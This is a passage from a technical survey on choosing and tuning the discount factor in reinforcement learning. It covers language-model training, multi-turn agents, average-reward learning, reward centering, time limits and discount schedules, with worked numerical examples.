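A designer could start training with γ below 1 and raise it gradually. Li and colleagues, who proved that TRPO's theoretical trust region vanishes at γ = 1, considered this as a way around their theorem but rejected it as impractical for language models. They argue that discounting suppresses the reward at the end of the answer, which is often the only reward. They also argue that raising γ during training would keep changing the scale of the rewards and could make training unstable. They report no experiments testing these arguments.

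Ayoub and colleagues trained successfully with a discount and a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct, which weakens the first part of the objection. GRPO also reduces the problem of scale, because its rescaling cancels the factor γ^K when all the correct answers to a question have the same length.

However, their models wrote fairly short answers, averaging fewer than 1,300 tokens. At γ = 0.9999, a correct answer with 1,000 reasoning tokens keeps 90% of its reward, but one with 30,000 keeps only 5%. Keeping 95% of the reward at 30,000 tokens requires γ of at least 0.9999983. The objection is also stronger for methods with a critic, since Yuan and colleagues found that training suffered when λ made the final reward decay over long answers.

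Ayoub and colleagues did not test a gradual increase in γ, so their results don't show whether it would be stable. The theoretical trust region would still vanish by the time γ reached 1.

### Agents that work in turns

Some language models work in turns, where the model writes text or code, receives feedback and tries again. The designer can apply the discount once per turn instead of once per token, so that a long turn is discounted no more than a short one.

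Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) did this in *Kevin* for a model that writes GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. In each attempt, the model wrote a kernel, received test results and timings, and revised its code. An incorrect kernel scored 0. A correct one scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, so one that ran at half the standard speed scored 0.8.

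A poor early kernel may lead to a good one later, but a turn that receives only its own score gets no credit for this. Baronio and colleagues found it inefficient to give every turn the best score of the whole attempt, which doesn't distinguish the turns that helped from those that didn't. They compared two compromises, a discounted sum of the current and later scores and the largest of the discounted scores. The table applies these rules to an attempt whose three kernels score 0, 0.8 and 1.8.

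| Rule | Credit for turn 1 | Credit for turn 2 | Credit for turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score only | 0 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Best score of the attempt | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Sum, γ = 0.4 | 0.61 | 1.52 | 1.80 |
| Sum, γ = 0.8 | 1.79 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| Maximum, γ = 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Maximum, γ = 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.44 | 1.80 |

With the sum and γ = 0.8, the slow second kernel gets more credit than the fast third one, because early turns have more later scores to add up. Training compared credits across all turns of a task, so the last turn could have been at a disadvantage. This may be one reason the lower discount worked better with the sum, although the experiments did not test this explanation.

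The sum with γ = 0.4 gave the best results when the model had eight turns, although it was weaker on the first turn. The maximum with γ = 0.8 did better with fewer turns. Baronio and colleagues trained the final model using the sum with γ = 0.4 and four turns per attempt.

In the evaluation, the final model had 16 attempts at each task, with eight turns per attempt. Its fastest correct kernels averaged 1.10 times the standard speed, compared with 0.85 times for a model trained on single turns. Both models produced a correct kernel for 82% of the tasks. This comparison shows the benefit of training on several turns but doesn't show the benefit of a particular γ.

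A γ of 0.4 per turn can be a very weak discount per token. Early in training, a turn could contain up to about 16,000 tokens, and over a turn of that length, 0.4 is equivalent to a discount of about 0.99994 per token. By comparison, a discount of 0.99 per token would shrink a reward by a factor of more than 20,000 over a turn of 1,000 tokens.

A discount factor of 0.4 may not suit other agents. Kevin had a fixed number of turns, so the discount couldn't make it stop early. Suppose instead that an agent is rewarded only for success, and can stop after 3 turns with an 80% chance of success or after 10 turns with a 90% chance. It chooses the 10-turn option only if γ is above (0.8/0.9)^(1/7) ≈ 0.983 per turn.

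Kevin's evaluation also counted only the fastest kernel in each attempt, whereas the training sum rewarded every good kernel, so the sum would not have matched the specification even with γ = 1. An undiscounted maximum over the current and later scores would have been closer, but Baronio and colleagues did not include it in the four combinations they compared.

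## Methods that keep a long horizon without a single low discount

Language models can train at γ = 1 because their episodes end and a single reward scores the whole outcome. A server that routes traffic indefinitely has no final step at which to give such a reward. For tasks like this, researchers have changed what the learner estimates instead of shortening its horizon.

### When the discount drops out of the ranking

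*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that discounting gives no usable objective for a task that never ends, at least when a neural network represents the policy. A table can represent a policy that has the highest discounted value in every state, but a network may be unable to. Among the policies the network can represent, one may be better in some states and another in others, so none is best until the designer decides how much each state counts.

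A natural choice is to weight each state by d(s), the long-run fraction of time the policy spends there. Now average both sides of the policy's Bellman equation with these weights. If the current state follows the distribution d, so does the next one, so the average next value equals the average current value. Writing V̄ for the average value and r̄ for the average reward gives the identity that Thomas used to analyse the common actor-critic update:

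V̄ = r̄ + γ·V̄, and therefore V̄ = r̄/(1−γ).

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so the discount changes only the scale of V̄. For any γ below 1, the policy with the highest V̄ also has the highest average reward.

Q-learning does not maximise average reward at every discount. Naik and colleagues give an example in which an agent at a junction can go left for 1 point immediately or right for 2 points on the fifth step. Suppose both loops return to the junction after five steps. Always going left then averages 0.2 points per step, and always going right averages 0.4. At γ = 0.5, V̄, the discounted value averaged over the states each policy visits, is 0.4 for left and 0.8 for right. But at the junction, going left is worth 1.03 and going right only 0.13, so Q-learning goes left. It goes right only when γ exceeds (1/2)^(1/4) ≈ 0.841. Q-learning compares values at the junction without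 counting the time the agent would later spend in states close to the larger reward.

### Episodes and fixed starting states

The discount drops out only because the weights d(s) change with the policy. If the weights come from a fixed distribution of starting states, the discounted return gives each policy a single score, and changing γ can change the ranking, as it does in the corridor. Discounted learning is then a proper optimization problem, but it may be the wrong one for an undiscounted specification. Naik and colleagues accept that episodic tasks have a clear objective, the sum of rewards in an episode. Their objection to weighting by starting states applies only to continuing tasks, where the agent may never see those states again.

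Restarting an episodic task whenever it ends lets a designer use average reward as the objective, but this can change which policy is best. The average reward per step is the mean return per episode divided by the mean episode length. In the corridor, this is 1 point for the left exit and 0.2 for the right, so an average-reward learner goes left, even though the right exit has the higher return. The two objectives are sure to agree only when every policy has the same mean episode length.

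*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) reports a difference of this kind in simulated walking robots. In its continuing version of the Humanoid task, a robot that is about to fall loses 10 points and returns to a starting position. A policy trained on this version with the actor-critic algorithm SAC earned 8.0 points per step and needed about 164 resets in 10,000 steps. A policy trained on the episodic version earned 6.2 points per step and needed 1.4 resets. If a fall is supposed to end the task, the first policy is much worse than its average reward suggests.

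### Learning values relative to the average

When the specification really is average reward, a learner can estimate that average and subtract it. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, call their version Differential Q-learning. It keeps a table Q and a single number R̄, its estimate of the best average reward. After action a in state s leads to reward r and state s′, it computes

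δ = r − R̄ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and then makes two updates:

- Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·δ
- R̄ ← R̄ + η·α·δ

Here α is the step size and η is a positive constant. The method updates the estimate R̄ using δ instead of the observed rewards because an exploring agent's average reward differs from that of the policy it is trying to learn.

In Mahadevan's example, once R̄ reaches 2, a trip round the 10-step mail loop adds 20 − 10 × 2 = 0 and a trip round the 5-step printer loop adds 5 − 5 × 2 = −5, so the learner prefers the mail loop. It would still prefer the mail loop if both loops were longer but had the same average reward per step, whereas a discounted learner would need a higher γ.

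Adding 100 to every entry of Q leaves δ unchanged, so the method determines the values only up to a constant. For the same reason, the backup is not a contraction. The convergence proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the solution is unique apart from the constant, and that the learner updates all state-action pairs with comparable frequency.

An older algorithm, RVI Q-learning, fixes the constant by subtracting a reference value, such as the value of one chosen state-action pair. Wan, Naik and Sutton compared it with Differential Q-learning on a queueing task, in which the agent decides which customers to admit to ten servers. RVI Q-learning's speed depended strongly on which of the 88 state-action pairs served as the reference, and pairs that rarely occurred worked badly. Differential Q-learning learned well over a wide range of α and η.

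Earlier convergence proofs also required step sizes that depend on how often the learner has visited each state, but practitioners don't use such step sizes. *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning* (Blaser, Wang and Zhang, 2026) addresses this gap between theory and practice for policy evaluation.

The proof does not carry over to neural networks. It relies on each update changing R̄ by η times the change in one entry of Q, which holds in a table, but an update to a network changes many values at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) shows that the usual update of R̄ can become unstable as networks get deeper, and that computing δ differently reduces the instability.

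### An average-reward version of soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a policy to maximize reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) removes SAC's discount. The critic's target is the reward, minus an estimate of the average reward including the bonus, plus the value of the next state. This target determines the values only up to an additive constant, so the algorithm subtracts the network's output at one fixed input from all its values to keep the constant from drifting.

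The motivating example for average-reward SAC is Swimmer, a simulated robot that propels itself by bending its joints. With the default γ of 0.99, ordinary SAC scored far below what is possible. It could solve the task after careful tuning of γ, but learning curves averaged over 30 random seeds showed that performance was still quite sensitive to the exact value. The average-reward version performed well with no γ to tune. The experiment shows that a poorly chosen discount can hurt performance, but it doesn't show a limit on what discounted learning can do, since tuned SAC also solved Swimmer.

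On six simulated robots with 20 seeds each, the new algorithm learned faster and reached better final scores than three earlier average-reward methods. It also outperformed discounted SAC in the environments where Adamczyk and colleagues compared the two.

Average-reward training replaces γ with another choice, the size of the penalty for termination. The method needs a task that never ends, so the algorithm treats each termination as a jump back to a starting state, with a penalty. Earlier work fixed the penalty at 100, while Adamczyk and colleagues set it to ten times a running average of recent rewards. They write that even defining the best penalty is an open question. Its size can matter a great deal. When Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu raised it from 1 to 100 on Humanoid, resets under SAC fell from about 215 to 2 per 10,000 steps, and the reward per step, excluding penalties, stayed at 7.6.

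### How much data average-reward learning needs

Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) study temporal-difference (TD) learning for a fixed policy in *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning*. They remove the arbitrary constant by requiring the values to average zero over the states the policy visits. If the learner subtracts this average after every backup, the combined operation is a contraction even without a discount and has a single solution.

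Estimating the subtracted term requires multiplying two averages. Using the same sample for both biases the estimate, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. Tian and colleagues therefore use two independent runs of the policy. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy then grows as 1/κ², where κ measures how strongly the data constrain the values. Most comparable earlier analyses gave 1/κ⁴, though they defined κ slightly differently. A version that uses only one run typically has the 1/κ⁴ rate again.

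In the corresponding discounted result, κ contains the factor 1−γ, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the number of samples by 100. The average-reward κ has no such factor, but it is small when the agent moves slowly between parts of the task. If the agent switches between two states with probability p per step and learns a separate value for each, κ equals p whenever p is at most 1/2. At p = 0.01, 1/κ² is 10,000. Removing the discount therefore replaces a horizon the designer chooses with the task's own timescale, which the designer can't adjust. The theory covers only policy evaluation, not policy improvement, and only for tables and linear combinations of fixed features.

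### Reward centering

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, keep the discount but subtract the estimated average reward from every reward. The learner then estimates

V_γ(s) − r̄/(1−γ),

which no longer contains the large term that all states share.

They illustrate this with an agent that moves from A to B to C and back to A, earning 3 points on the move from A to B and nothing otherwise. The average reward is 1 point per move.

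| γ | Shared term, r̄/(1−γ) | Plain values of A, B and C | Centred values of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

In each row, the plain values average to the shared term, as the identity for V̄ implies. The difference between A and B stays close to 2, and after centring, a small percentage error no longer obscures it.

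Naik and colleagues measured the size of learned values on the queueing task. With ordinary Q-learning, the typical value was 268 at γ = 0.99 and 1,434 at γ = 0.999, compared with 0.42 and 0.51 with centring. A good policy earns about 2.7 points per step, so the true values at γ = 0.999 should be near 2,700. The uncentred learner had apparently got only about halfway there when training ended. Its performance got worse at high discount factors, while the centred learner's kept improving up to γ = 1 for a wide range of settings.

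In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant from every reward shifts every policy's return equally, so centring does not change which policy is optimal and can't correct a discount that is too low. At γ = 0.5, a centred learner at the junction still goes left. However, centring can make a higher γ practical. It also makes γ easier to change during training, because most of the change in the values is in the shared term.

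The estimate of the average reward has to be accurate, because an error of k leaves an offset of k/(1−γ) in every state's value. At γ = 0.999, an error of 0.01 leaves an offset of 10.

### Centring when episodes end

Centring can ruin an episodic task. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The average reward is −1, so subtracting it makes every reward 0, and the agent has no reason to reach the goal.

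*Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) solves this with reward shaping. If the learner subtracts b from each reward, the method sets the value of the terminal state to −b/(1−γ), the discounted return from staying there forever and earning 0 − b per step. In the example with γ = 0.99 and b = −1, the terminal state is worth 100. Reaching the goal in three steps then has a discounted return of 97.0, against 95.1 for five steps, so the shorter route is again better. Every route's return is exactly 100 higher than without centring.

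This formula divides by zero at γ = 1, so they also give a version for undiscounted episodes. It leaves the rewards of ordinary steps unchanged and sets the terminal state's value to −b. Then b represents the part of the value that all states share, and the network learns only the differences. De Asis and colleagues report that centring can reduce the experience needed in episodic tasks, across several algorithms and environments.

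### Tests on larger continuing tasks

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu tested centring with DDPG (the predecessor of TD3), TD3, SAC and PPO on 15 continuing robot tasks. The table gives their results for the Humanoid version with resets. Each entry shows how much a method's final performance, measured as improvement over a random policy, changes when γ is raised from 0.99.

| Algorithm | Plain, γ = 0.999 | Centred, γ = 0.999 | Centred, γ = 1 |
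|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −75% | −3% | −3% |
| TD3 | −53% | −13% | −1% |
| SAC | −68% | −9% | −10% |
| PPO | −42% | −7% | −9% |

They did not run the plain versions at γ = 1, because the values can grow without limit.

Centring prevented most of the performance loss here, but not in every task. In tasks without any resets, raising γ to 1 still lowered centred SAC's performance by 54% on HumanoidStandup and 48% on a modified Ant robot. None of the algorithms had learned either task reasonably well at γ = 0.99, so these results may reflect poor exploration more than the discount. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu conclude that tuning γ can still be worthwhile, whereas Naik and colleagues had found no loss at high discount factors in smaller tasks.

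Centring improved SAC's performance by 158% on average over the 15 tasks, but most of that came from Swimmer, where the gain was 2,273%. The average gain on the other 14 tasks was 7%. Centring helped much more consistently when the experimenters added 100 to every reward, which severely impaired most of the learners without centring but barely affected those with it.

### Counting down a fixed horizon

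Another way to avoid a discount is to predict the plain sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps. De Asis (2024), in *Explorations in the Foundations of Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, develops temporal-difference methods for such predictions. The learner keeps a separate value for each number of steps left:

V_h(s) = expected value of r + V_{h−1}(s′), with V_0 = 0.

Each horizon's estimate is updated from the estimate for the next shorter horizon, so no estimate depends on itself. In the textbook example where a state's value is estimated as w and its successor's as 2w, ordinary updates can make w grow without limit. With a separate parameter w_h for each horizon, w_1 has a target of 0 and settles there, then w_2 settles, and so on. Errors can double from one horizon to the next before the estimates settle, but they can't feed back and grow forever. This guarantee doesn't hold if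 a network shares parameters between horizons.

The method needs one prediction per horizon, or 1,000 predictions for a 1,000-step task. If each target adds up ten observed rewards before it bootstraps, the learner needs only every tenth horizon, but the targets become noisier. Even 1,000 predictions seem manageable, since Zhang and colleagues' PPO critic predicted 1,024 horizons with shared features.

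The policy should also shorten its horizon by one after each step. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, waiting earns 0.001 per step, and finishing earns 1 and ends the episode. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then finish, for a total of 1.099. An agent that looks 100 steps ahead at every step always finds it slightly better to wait once more, so it never finishes and earns 0.1.

### Adding up differences between discounts

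Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating Value Functions Across Time-Scales*, split a long-horizon value into parts. The first is the value at a low discount, and each later part is the difference between the values at two neighbouring discounts. For walking right in the corridor, the parts at discounts of 0.9, 0.99 and 1 are 0.775, 1.052 and 0.173, which add up to the undiscounted value of 2. For walking left, they are 1, 0 and 0.

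Each difference D = V_γ′ − V_γ has its own Bellman equation,

D(s) = expected value of (γ′ − γ)·V_γ(s′) + γ′·D(s′).

The value at the lower discount replaces the reward. The short-horizon part can learn quickly with settings that suit it, while the later parts add distant rewards more slowly.

However, the last part still bootstraps with the highest discount, so at γ′ = 1 its backup contracts no more than the original does. The gain must come from treating the parts differently, because if they all use the same linear features and step size, their one-step updates add up to exactly the ordinary update at the highest discount. Romoff and colleagues report improvements over standard temporal-difference learning in some settings, but the method needs an extra value function for each discount.

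### Learning many horizons at once

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) trains a network with a separate output for each of several discounts. Averaging exponential discounts can produce other weightings, such as the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + k·t) for a reward t steps away. With k = 0.01, this weight initially falls by about 1% per step, like γ = 0.99, but it is still 0.09 after 1,000 steps, when the exponential weight is almost zero.

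Hyperbolic weights keep distant rewards significant, but they still discount rewards, and they can make an agent reverse its plans. With k = 1, an agent choosing ten steps in advance prefers 2 points at step 12 to 1 point at step 10. When step 10 arrives, it takes the 1 point, because 2 points two steps later are worth only 0.67. The weights also sum to infinity, so Naik and colleagues (2019) restrict them to episodes of limited length.

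For an undiscounted task, the more useful finding from Fedus and colleagues is that predicting values for many horizons often improved Rainbow, a strong deep Q-learning agent, whether or not the agent used hyperbolic weights to choose actions. This agrees with the later evidence from Zhang and colleagues and from Che and colleagues that short-horizon predictions can help a network learn features for long ones. The extra outputs add little computation when they share most of the network, but the output used to choose actions still needs a discount high enough for the task.

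### Rewards that imitate the undiscounted return

While logarithmic mapping changes how a learner stores its values at a low discount, other methods change the rewards. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, learn a substitute reward for which short-horizon training leads to the best total reward over a finite task. The recursion for the undiscounted return shows how this is possible:

G_t = r_t + G_{t+1} = [r_t + (1−γ)·G_{t+1}] + γ·G_{t+1}.

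If the expression in brackets is used as the reward, the discounted return equals the original total. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, each of the first nine moves to the right earns 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the last still earns 2. After discounting, the first nine moves contribute 1.23 and the last contributes 0.77, which add up to 2, so walking right beats walking left.

Tessler and Mannor prove that a suitable substitute exists and report better long-horizon returns on simulated robots. But the bracket contains the undiscounted future return, which was hard to estimate in the first place. If every estimate of that return is too high by x, each substitute reward is too high by (1−γ)·x, and over a long episode the discounted return is too high by nearly x. The future return also depends on the policy, so a substitute learned from old behaviour can become wrong as the policy improves.

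Yin and colleagues, who also proposed adjusting the terminal value, change the rewards in stored trajectories so that an off-policy learner, which reuses old experience, can train with a discount while aiming for the total return. They report that this method, trajectory calibration, made performance less sensitive to γ and improved it on long trajectories.

Changing the rewards so that each trajectory's discounted return equals its original undiscounted total leaves the variance of the return unchanged. For example, dividing the reward at step t by γ^t restores the total, but at γ = 0.99 it multiplies the reward at step 1,000 by about 23,000. Any benefit has to come either from bootstrapping, where errors still shrink by a factor of γ at each backup, or from a learned substitute for the rewards that averages the noise over many trajectories.

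## Choosing, testing and reporting a training discount

Reward centering and the other long-horizon methods make a high γ easier to use, but most of them still require choosing γ, and that choice should start with the task. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) observe in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that practitioners usually treat γ as another setting to tune and think little about how it affects the learned policy.

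### The measure and the longest delay

The designer first writes down the undiscounted measure for judging the finished policy. Its exact wording matters because it affects how much the policy has to plan for. *TD-MPC2* (2023), which trains simulated robots, counts an episode as a success only if the robot is succeeding at the final step, so a robot that picks up an object and then drops it has failed. The robot would have less to plan for if success at any step were enough.

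The next quantity to find is the longest delay between a decisive action and the reward it changes. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes the Atari game Skiing as a standard hard case. Each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the only reward comes at the end of the run, so the delay for the first gate is almost the whole episode.

In many tasks the delay is much shorter than the episode. Samiei and colleagues trained tabular learners to collect 40 rewards scattered over a grid, with up to 5,000 steps per episode. The best effective horizon was about 16 steps when the rewards lay close together and 32 when they were more spread out. In a task with a large reward that disappears after 2,116 steps, the best horizon was 128 steps. However, the learners observed only their position and orientation, not which rewards they had already collected, and this may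 have favoured short horizons.

If the designer knows the sizes of the competing rewards, the threshold formula gives the horizon needed: k/ln(b/a) steps for a larger reward b that arrives k steps after a smaller reward a. If not, a reasonable start is to keep at least half the weight at the longest delay D, which means γ = 0.5^(1/D). For D = 200 this gives 0.9965. (Span-based rules offer guarantees for tasks that never end, but they need a quantity that designers rarely know.)

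### Two kinds of time limit

An episode may stop after 1,000 steps because the task ends there, as a timed match does, or because the designer resets an indefinitely continuing task only to collect more varied experience. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that the two cases need different code.

| Time limit | Policy and critic observe the time left | Target at the limit | Is γ = 1 possible? |
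|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the task | Yes | Reward only | Yes |
| Only for training | No | Reward + γ·V(next state) | Only if the total reward stays finite |

Their simplest example shows why an agent needs to observe the time when the limit is part of the task. The agent can stay where it is for 0 points or jump for 1 point, after which it loses 1 point on every remaining step. It should jump on the last step, but if it can't observe the time, it does best never to jump.

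If the time limit exists only for training, the learner should keep bootstrapping when time runs out and drop the future value only at a real ending, such as a fall. With this correction, a simulated one-legged robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. When the time limit was part of the task, a robot that observed the time learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. This is the best policy for the timed task, but it would be a bad one if the robot had to keep going.

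Confusing the two cases does more harm at high discount factors. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step in a 1,000-step episode and never fails. With k steps left, its remaining return at γ = 0.99 is within 10% of 100 whenever k is at least 230. At γ = 1, the remaining return is k, which ranges from 1 to 1,000. A critic that can't observe the time has to predict one value for every k.

Pardo and colleagues found the same pattern with PPO on simulated robots. Adding the remaining time to the input improved performance at γ = 0.99 and helped even more at γ = 1, where the version without it often diverged. A designer who finds γ = 1 unstable should therefore check the time limit before attributing the problem to the discount. Zhang and colleagues gave their PPO learners the time step and still got the best results with a critic discount below 1, so the time limit isn't the only possible cause.

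### A first value

*TD-MPC2* sets γ from the expected episode length T:

γ = 1 − 5/T, limited to the range from 0.95 to 0.995.

The effective horizon is then a fifth of the episode, but never less than 20 steps or more than 200. T is the number of decisions the agent makes per episode. In the DMControl robot tasks, an episode has 1,000 simulator steps and the agent repeats each action twice, so T = 500 and γ = 0.99, the most common value for those tasks. Manipulation tasks with T = 100 use γ = 0.95. When the length varies or is unknown, the paper suggests using the average length, an informed guess or γ = 0.99.

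Under this formula, a reward on the last step has a weight of only about 0.7% at the first step. That may be acceptable for a walking robot that earns rewards continually, but it would hide most of the effect of an early mistake in Skiing. The upper limit also gives a 10,000-step task the same 200-step horizon as a 1,000-step task. If the formula gives a much shorter horizon than the longest delay requires, the designer should centre the search on the horizon that the delay requires.

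### Changing the step length

A discount per step has no fixed meaning in seconds. To keep the same horizon in real time when the step length changes, the designer uses

γ_new = γ_old^(new step length / old step length).

If a controller with γ = 0.99 goes from 20 to 50 steps per second, each step shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02 seconds. Keeping the horizon at about 5 seconds then requires a discount of 0.99^(0.02/0.05) ≈ 0.996. The λ of generalised advantage estimation needs the same conversion, for example from 0.95 to about 0.98. A fixed reward per step also needs rescaling, because the faster controller would otherwise collect 2.5 times as much per second.

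*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports horizons in seconds, calculated as the step length divided by 1−γ. It describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the team game Dota 2 with PPO and acted every 0.133 seconds. A discount of 0.99 would have given the system a horizon of 13 seconds in a game that lasts 40 minutes on average.

### Running the sweep

Candidate discounts should be evenly spaced in the logarithm of the effective horizon. If a designer tries 0.90, 0.91 and so on up to 0.99, nine of the ten values have horizons of 50 steps or fewer. Samiei and colleagues instead used 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on up to 0.998, which roughly doubles the horizon each time, and added γ = 1.

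Automatic tuning needs care too, because a broad search can miss a useful discount. Nguyen and colleagues let a tuning program choose seven PPO settings for their genetic algorithm task, with γ anywhere from 0.8 to 1. Only 5% of that range lies above 0.99. The program chose γ = 0.986, and PPO's best policies with the tuned settings were slower than with the defaults at three of the four problem sizes. In a separate sweep with the same scaled reward, γ = 1 gave PPO its fastest policies at three of the four sizes. The program also changed five other settings, so the comparison with the defaults doesn't isolate the effect of γ.

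The designer should tune the learning rate separately for each γ, and scale or center the rewards so that large value estimates don't put high discount factors at a disadvantage. Otherwise the sweep will be biased toward the γ for which the other settings were originally tuned, often 0.99. The designer should rank the results only by undiscounted return, because discounted returns at different values of γ are on different scales.

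Several seeds are necessary, and the final score should come from new seeds. The best of six noisy averages is probably a little too high by chance, so reporting it would overstate the policy's performance.

### How much the choice matters

*AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed discounts on two simulated robots, with five seeds per setting. The table gives the mean scores.

| γ | SAC, Humanoid | SAC, Ant | PPO, Humanoid | PPO, Ant |
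|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 724 | 1,223 | 305 | 750 |
| 0.95 | 3,280 | 3,237 | 349 | 823 |
| 0.97 | 6,185 | 3,602 | 315 | 893 |
| 0.98 | 6,346 | 3,761 | 356 | 995 |
| 0.99 | 5,371 | 3,101 | 412 | 990 |
| 0.999 | 5,576 | 918 | 448 | 1,034 |

The best discount depended on the algorithm as well as the task. On Ant, raising γ from 0.98 to 0.999 cut SAC's score by three quarters but slightly raised PPO's. However, PPO scored far below SAC on both robots, so a high discount might still hurt a PPO agent that has learned the task well.

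The effects of small changes in γ are hard to measure. For SAC on Ant, 0.98 beat 0.99 by 660 points, but scores varied so much between seeds that the standard error of the difference is about 830. Five seeds are enough to rule out 0.9 and 0.999 but not to separate 0.98 from 0.99. A grid that doubles the horizon at each step is therefore fine enough for a first sweep.

### Telling too low from too high

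When γ is too low, training often appears to go well. The learning curves are smooth, results are similar across seeds and the critic predicts discounted returns accurately, but the policy takes small early rewards or puts off necessary penalties. To test for this, the designer can resume training from the finished policy at a higher γ and see whether the undiscounted score improves. The comparison needs a second copy trained for the same extra time at the old γ.

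OpenAI's researchers ran this test on a skilled Dota 2 agent trained with a horizon of 3 minutes. Longer horizons, up to 6 to 12 minutes, raised its win rate, but the gains were smaller at the upper end. They started from a skilled agent because they did not expect a beginner to plan far ahead at any discount.

A check that takes less effort uses recorded episodes. The designer scores several policies by both their undiscounted return and their discounted return at the training γ. If the two scores rank the policies differently, the training objective favors a policy with lower undiscounted return over one with higher.

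When γ is too high, the critic's values may drift from the returns the agent receives. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that when they let a deep Q-learner's γ rise past 0.99 on two Atari games, its value estimates became far too high and its scores fell sharply. Comparing the critic's predictions with observed returns discounted by the same γ can reveal this drift. If the predictions are too high, the next step is to lower the learning rate while keeping γ fixed. If the values and scores then recover, the horizon itself was not the problem.

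A wide spread between seeds is a less reliable sign. With SAC on Ant, the standard deviation was about 1,700 points at γ = 0.98 and 645 at 0.975, but only 18 at 0.999, where every run did badly. The spread can also be wide because γ is close to a threshold, so that some runs settle on one policy and some on another.

### Raising the discount during training

A schedule starts with a short horizon, which is easier to learn, and lengthens it later. After every 250,000 steps, François-Lavet and colleagues applied

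γ ← 1 − 0.98·(1 − γ),

which lengthens the horizon by about 2%. The discount reached 0.99 after 20 million steps, which implies a starting value of about 0.95.

At that point, the average score was higher than with a fixed γ of 0.99 on four of five Atari games: by 64% on Q-bert, 50% on Seaquest, 18% on Enduro and 12% on Beam Rider. It was 2% lower on Breakout. The Seaquest average is misleading because two of the five runs scored above 11,000, while the other three scored about 2,600, lower than every run with a fixed discount. The researchers explain that a low discount factor reduces exploration, so an agent can get stuck before it discovers the more rewarding parts of the game. In one such case, temporarily increasing random actions got the agent unstuck.

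After 50 million steps, the schedule alone scored 8% to 14% higher on three of six games and slightly lower on the other three. When the learning rate also started at twice its usual value and fell as γ rose, scores were higher than with the original settings on all six games. The experiments did not test the falling learning rate with a fixed γ, so the learning rate may account for much of that gain.

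OpenAI Five's horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds over ten months, while its developers also changed many other things. They then trained a second agent from scratch with a simpler schedule, from 180 to 360 seconds, and it won more than 98% of its games against the final version of the first agent. The 840-second horizon was therefore not necessary to reach that level of play, although the resumed-training test suggests it could still help.

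*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) used a much quicker schedule in BBF, an agent that learns Atari games from about two hours of play. BBF partly resets its network every 40,000 updates. Over the 10,000 updates after each reset, γ rises from 0.97 to 0.997 and the number of observed rewards in each target falls from 10 to 3. The discount schedule outperformed a fixed discount across 26 games. Murphy ranks the rising discount seventh among BBF's components, behind the larger network, more frequent updates, resets, the changing number of observed rewards, weight decay and an extra training task in which the network predicts its own later features.

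A schedule still needs a final γ, which can be chosen with the usual sweep. Training should then continue at that value long enough for the policy to adapt, because a policy recently trained with a short horizon may still act as if the horizon were short.

### Letting the learner choose

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained Agent57 to follow 32 policies, each with its own discount, from 0.99 to 0.9999, and its own strength of bonus for exploring. At the start of each episode, a policy is chosen by a bandit algorithm, which balances trying options whose rewards are uncertain against repeating those that have done well. The bandit's reward is the undiscounted game score, so a short-sighted policy isn't chosen more often just because it does well under its own discount.

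Long-horizon policies learn slowly and perform poorly at first, so a bandit could stop choosing them before they improve. While collecting training data, Agent57's bandit therefore picks a policy at random half the time, and otherwise judges policies only by the last 160 episodes. Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, but it included several other improvements, so this result doesn't measure how much the choice of discount contributed.

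Meta-gradient methods, which Xu, van Hasselt and Silver introduced for this purpose in 2018, adjust γ by gradient descent. The learner updates its policy using the current γ, scores the new policy on fresh experience, and calculates whether a slightly different γ would have led to a better score. The scoring step is the weak point for long tasks. If the score itself uses a discount of 0.99, rewards 1,000 steps away barely affect it. The score also reflects the effect of γ after only one or a few updates, which can favour discounts that help quickly over those that help later.

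Wang and colleagues let γ depend on the state. In AdaGamma, a small network outputs a discount γ(s) between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. The obvious way to train it is to reduce the critic's squared error,

(r + γ(s)·V(s′) − V(s))².

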